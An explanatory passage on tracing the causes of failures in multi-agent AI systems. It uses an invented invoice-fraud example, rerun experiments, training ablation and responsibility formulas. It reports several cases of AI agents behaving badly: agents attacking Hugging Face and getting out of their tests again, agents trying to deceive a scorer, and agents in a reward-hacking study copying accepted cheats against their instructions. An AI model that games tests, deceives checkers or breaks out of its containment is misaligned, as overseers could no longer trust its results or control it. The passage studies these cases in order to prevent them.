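To rerun the invoice case, the company's engineers would first restore the system to its state just before the fraudster's email arrived. They would need the same language model versions, instructions, permissions and supplier records, and the text each agent had already received. They would also connect the payment agent to a simulated bank so that it could not send real money.

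They would then run the system many times without changing anything. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the payment agent might check the supplier in one run and skip the check in the next. Suppose the company loses the $40,000 in 60 of 100 unchanged runs. The engineers then make one change, run the system another 100 times and compare. These results are invented:

| What the engineers change | Losses in 100 runs |
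|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| They remove the false invoice | 0 |
| They limit the permission to $1,000 | 0 |
| They tell the mail agent to hold bills from unknown suppliers | 15 |
| They tell the payment agent to check every supplier | 20 |
| They give both agents their new instructions | 5 |

The last row tests both changes together. The mail agent's new instruction alone leaves a quarter of the losses, and the payment agent's alone leaves a third. If the two work independently, together they should leave a twelfth, or 5 out of 60. A much higher figure would mean that both instructions mostly prevent the same losses.

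Rerunning the agents with a new instruction tests a possible repair, but an agent may ignore the instruction. To find out whether skipping the check changed the outcome, the engineers could force the check to run and give the payment agent the result.

A reviewer usually wants to know about one particular loss. These rates describe what tends to happen, but they still help. The company loses the money in 60 runs without the instruction to check and in 20 with it, so at most 20 of the 60 losses would have happened even with the instruction. If the reruns are faithful to the real system, the chance that the instruction would have prevented the real loss is at least two-thirds.

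The number of runs matters too. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on that 40-point difference is about 12 points either way. With ten runs of each, it is about 39 points, and the engineers could hardly be sure that the instruction helped.

Testing pairs is most important when one agent can back up another. If the company also runs the fallback agent that retries unpaid invoices overnight, switching off either agent alone might leave the loss rate near 60, while switching off both would reduce it to zero. A reviewer who tested only single changes would conclude that neither agent caused the losses. Four factors give six pairs and 16 combinations in all, which is manageable, but a trace with 30 steps gives 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations, so the engineers would still have to choose which factors to test.

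### Production settings at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, the benchmark from the incident. OpenAI found that this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the same instructions and surrounding software as customers' versions.

This is better evidence about the missing safeguards than a timeline, because it compares what a model does with and without them. It supports OpenAI's view that running the tests without those safeguards contributed to the attack. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which change mattered. OpenAI would have to test each change separately to find out.

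In its technical report, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it tested. It is unclear which production software was involved, because one passage refers to ChatGPT's and another to that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also does not give the starting rate, which affects how much danger remains. If a company launches tens of thousands of agents, a fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave a serious danger, while a fall from 1% to 0.01% would leave a much smaller one.

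The result also doesn't rule out the model's training as a cause. OpenAI tested the change that was easier to make, but if a model attacks only when it has both a certain kind of training and weak instructions, changing either one would prevent the attack.

OpenAI also ran its current monitoring system over records from the incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test did not cover how staff would have responded. They had let the tests continue after the June alert, so another alert might not have stopped the attack.

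The company had already done something like a rerun by accident when it restarted the tests in early July and the agents got out again. But this was only one repetition, and several things had changed at once, so it is weak evidence about any single factor.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

The most thorough use of this method comes from research rather than from an incident. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code submissions, each labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it.

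In one experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition. The last column shows the minimum share of the cheating that depended on seeing one accepted cheat, by the same reasoning as in the invoice case.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one | Smallest share that depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 54% |
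| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 71% |

An expert labelling one of these runs would probably mark the agent's decision to write cheating code as the decisive error, and correcting that decision would have prevented the cheat. But if the developers replaced that agent with a fresh copy and left the record unchanged, the copy would probably cheat too. An analyst who reads a single trace and has to name one agent would miss this.

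Agents responded to the label on the cheat as well as the code. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. Cheating also spread when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, as 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Agents apparently took from the record both a sign of what the system would allow and a working method.

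The instructions were part of the cause. In another comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, even though their record was empty. Only 4 of 68 cheated when the instructions left out that sentence. The first group also worked alone, while the second worked in teams. But only 7% of agents working alone had cheated in an earlier experiment, so the sentence is the more likely explanation.

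Vaid also changed factors in pairs. In one experiment, an honest agent's warning appeared with a cheat that the record either labelled as accepted or left unlabelled. After a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents still cheated when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it was unlabelled. An analyst who tested warnings only before any cheat had been accepted would therefore overestimate how well they work.

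The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A developer could therefore have prevented most of the cheating by changing the model, and some of it by changing the record.

Some of Vaid's results do not come from such controlled comparisons. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. Vaid planted only the first cheater. The later ones emerged during the experiment, and agents near one another might have cheated for some shared reason.

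Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so we can't use the percentages to predict how a payment agent would behave. The company in the invoice case could still use them to decide what to test. If the payment agent could see a list of earlier payments that marked an unchecked payment as "approved", the engineers could rerun the agent with that entry removed.

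### Removing part of the training

Changing the instructions or the record does not explain why a model responds to them as it does. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to search the training data for similar behaviour and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

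For the most thorough investigations, METR proposes *ablation*, which here means removing part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. OpenAI's agents had trained while an improvised message board existed, and they later built a new one. To test whether the first board contributed, OpenAI could train a second model without the episodes in which agents used it, then give both models the same tests. If the second model rarely looked for other agents, that would be much stronger evidence of the board's influence than a graph of unauthorised messages rising during training.

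Ablation takes far more computation than a rerun because each comparison needs a newly trained model. Training is also partly random, so two models trained in the same way can behave differently, and one model of each kind may not be enough for a comparison. Investigators could use smaller models or repeat only the last stage of training, but the result might not hold for the original model. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

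In the Hugging Face case, METR could do very little rerunning because it could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the most direct test of why the model had attacked. METR therefore had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote.

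### Two ways to divide responsibility

Reruns can show that several factors made a difference, but a reviewer may also want to know how much responsibility each one bears. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. If the smallest such number is k, then:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

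If a candidate wins an election 6–5, the result depends on each of the six winning votes. No other vote has to change first, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

The *Shapley share* divides the harm itself. A factor's share is the average increase in harm when that factor is added, taken over every order in which the factors could be added one at a time. In the invoice case, the loss occurs only when all four factors are present, so the last one added brings the whole loss. Each factor comes last in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/4, or $10,000.

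| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice: all four factors necessary | 1 each | 1/4 each |
| Two payment agents approve, either one enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Four agents approve, any three enough | 1/2 each | 1/4 each |
| Twenty deliveries arrive, room for twelve | 1/8 each | 1/20 each |

Both formulas treat the four factors in the invoice case equally. The model of Icard and colleagues, which takes norms into account, predicted that people would see the fraud as a far stronger cause than the forwarding, and the permission as a stronger cause if it broke a policy. Neither formula includes norms, so breaking a policy doesn't change the permission's degree of responsibility or its Shapley share.

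Parties with the same degree of responsibility may deserve different treatment. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definition, so a fraudster and an employee who accepted the default settings get the same degree. They define a separate *degree of blame*, which is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

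Lengthening the list of factors also affects the two formulas differently. If the reviewer splits the payment agent into a language model and a payment tool, both necessary, every factor still has a degree of 1. But the Shapley shares must add up to the whole loss, so the employee's share falls from 1/4 to 1/5, while the two parts of the agent together get 2/5. Carro and Lagnado's participants also saw the user as less of a cause when the story divided the AI in two. A company that used Shapley shares to divide the cost would first need to agree on the list of factors.

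Reviewers can also compute Shapley shares from the loss rates in reruns. In the invented results above, the company loses the money in 5 runs out of 100 if both agents have their new instructions and in 60 if neither does. Leaving out the mail agent's instruction adds 15 losses if the payment agent has its own and 45 if it doesn't, for an average of 30. Leaving out the payment agent's instruction adds 10 losses if the mail agent has its own and 40 if it doesn't, for an average of 25. The missing instruction to the mail agent therefore gets a slightly larger share of the 55 extra losses, although only the payment agent broke a company policy.

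### What the engineers cannot restore

Detecting rare harms takes many reruns. If the engineers see no losses in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To be reasonably confident that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 runs without a loss. Vendors may also have updated or withdrawn the model by the time an investigation begins, and testing its successor doesn't establish how the original model behaves.

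An agent's earlier conversation can be an important part of its state. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the conversation continued from the first problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat there cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Engineers who restarted a payment agent from its notes might therefore fail to reproduce what it did and wrongly conclude that its earlier work had no influence.

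With many agents, the order of events also matters. The transcripts METR received had no times for individual actions, though its team reconstructed approximate ones. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Nobody could use them to restore about 1,200 agents to their state on the morning of July 11, with each having read the same messages as before.

Human decisions are even harder to rerun. The engineers can change the employee's permission, but a rerun cannot show whether the employee would have followed a stricter policy. A narrower permission would have required a person to approve the payment, and the engineers would have to guess how carefully that person would have read the invoice. Volunteers could stand in for the approver, but they would probably read more carefully than someone with fifty invoices to approve in one morning.

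A rerun sends the fraudster's same email every time, but a real fraudster whose email failed might try the web form next. Reruns can therefore make a filter look more effective than it is. Agents can adapt too, but engineers can let an agent look for another route in the rerun and count how often it finds one.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises the simulated bank as a test. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that they wrongly believed would check their methods, so what agents believe about a test can affect what they do. When the original harm was a break-in, reproducing it safely requires stronger isolation than the system had the first time.

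### Which alternative to run

Even with a perfect copy of the system, the engineers must choose what to change. They could limit the permission to $1,000, which would stop the payment, or to $50,000, which would not. Whether "the broad permission" made a difference depends on which limit they compare it with. The natural choice is the limit the company considers proper, so norms affect the result before anyone has judged the cause.

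The formal theories require the same choice. Chockler and Halpern describe a version of their definition that considers only "allowable" alternatives, so that unreasonable ones can't be used to establish a cause. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a refined definition that accounts for what is normal and typical. With either definition, someone still has to decide what counts as allowable or normal.

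Choosing which change to test can also reproduce the bias that a rerun might otherwise correct. A reviewer who notices the skipped supplier check will want to test it first, because the policy makes it easy to imagine the check being done. If the company can run only three tests, it may never try a one-day hold on payments to new suppliers. The results would then correctly confirm that the skipped check contributed, but the report would not mention the hold.

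Reviewers can reduce this risk by writing down the alternatives before they see any results, as Vaid did with the comparisons in each experiment. The list should include changes that nobody had a duty to make, and some that ought to make no difference, such as correcting the names of the payment agent's files. If the loss rate stays at 60 in 100 when the agent follows the naming rule, the reviewer has good evidence that breaking the rule was not a cause.

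The engineers should also run each promising alternative on genuine invoices. An instruction to hold every bill from an unfamiliar supplier might prevent most frauds but also delay the first payment to every new supplier. The company would then have to decide whether the protection was worth the delay.
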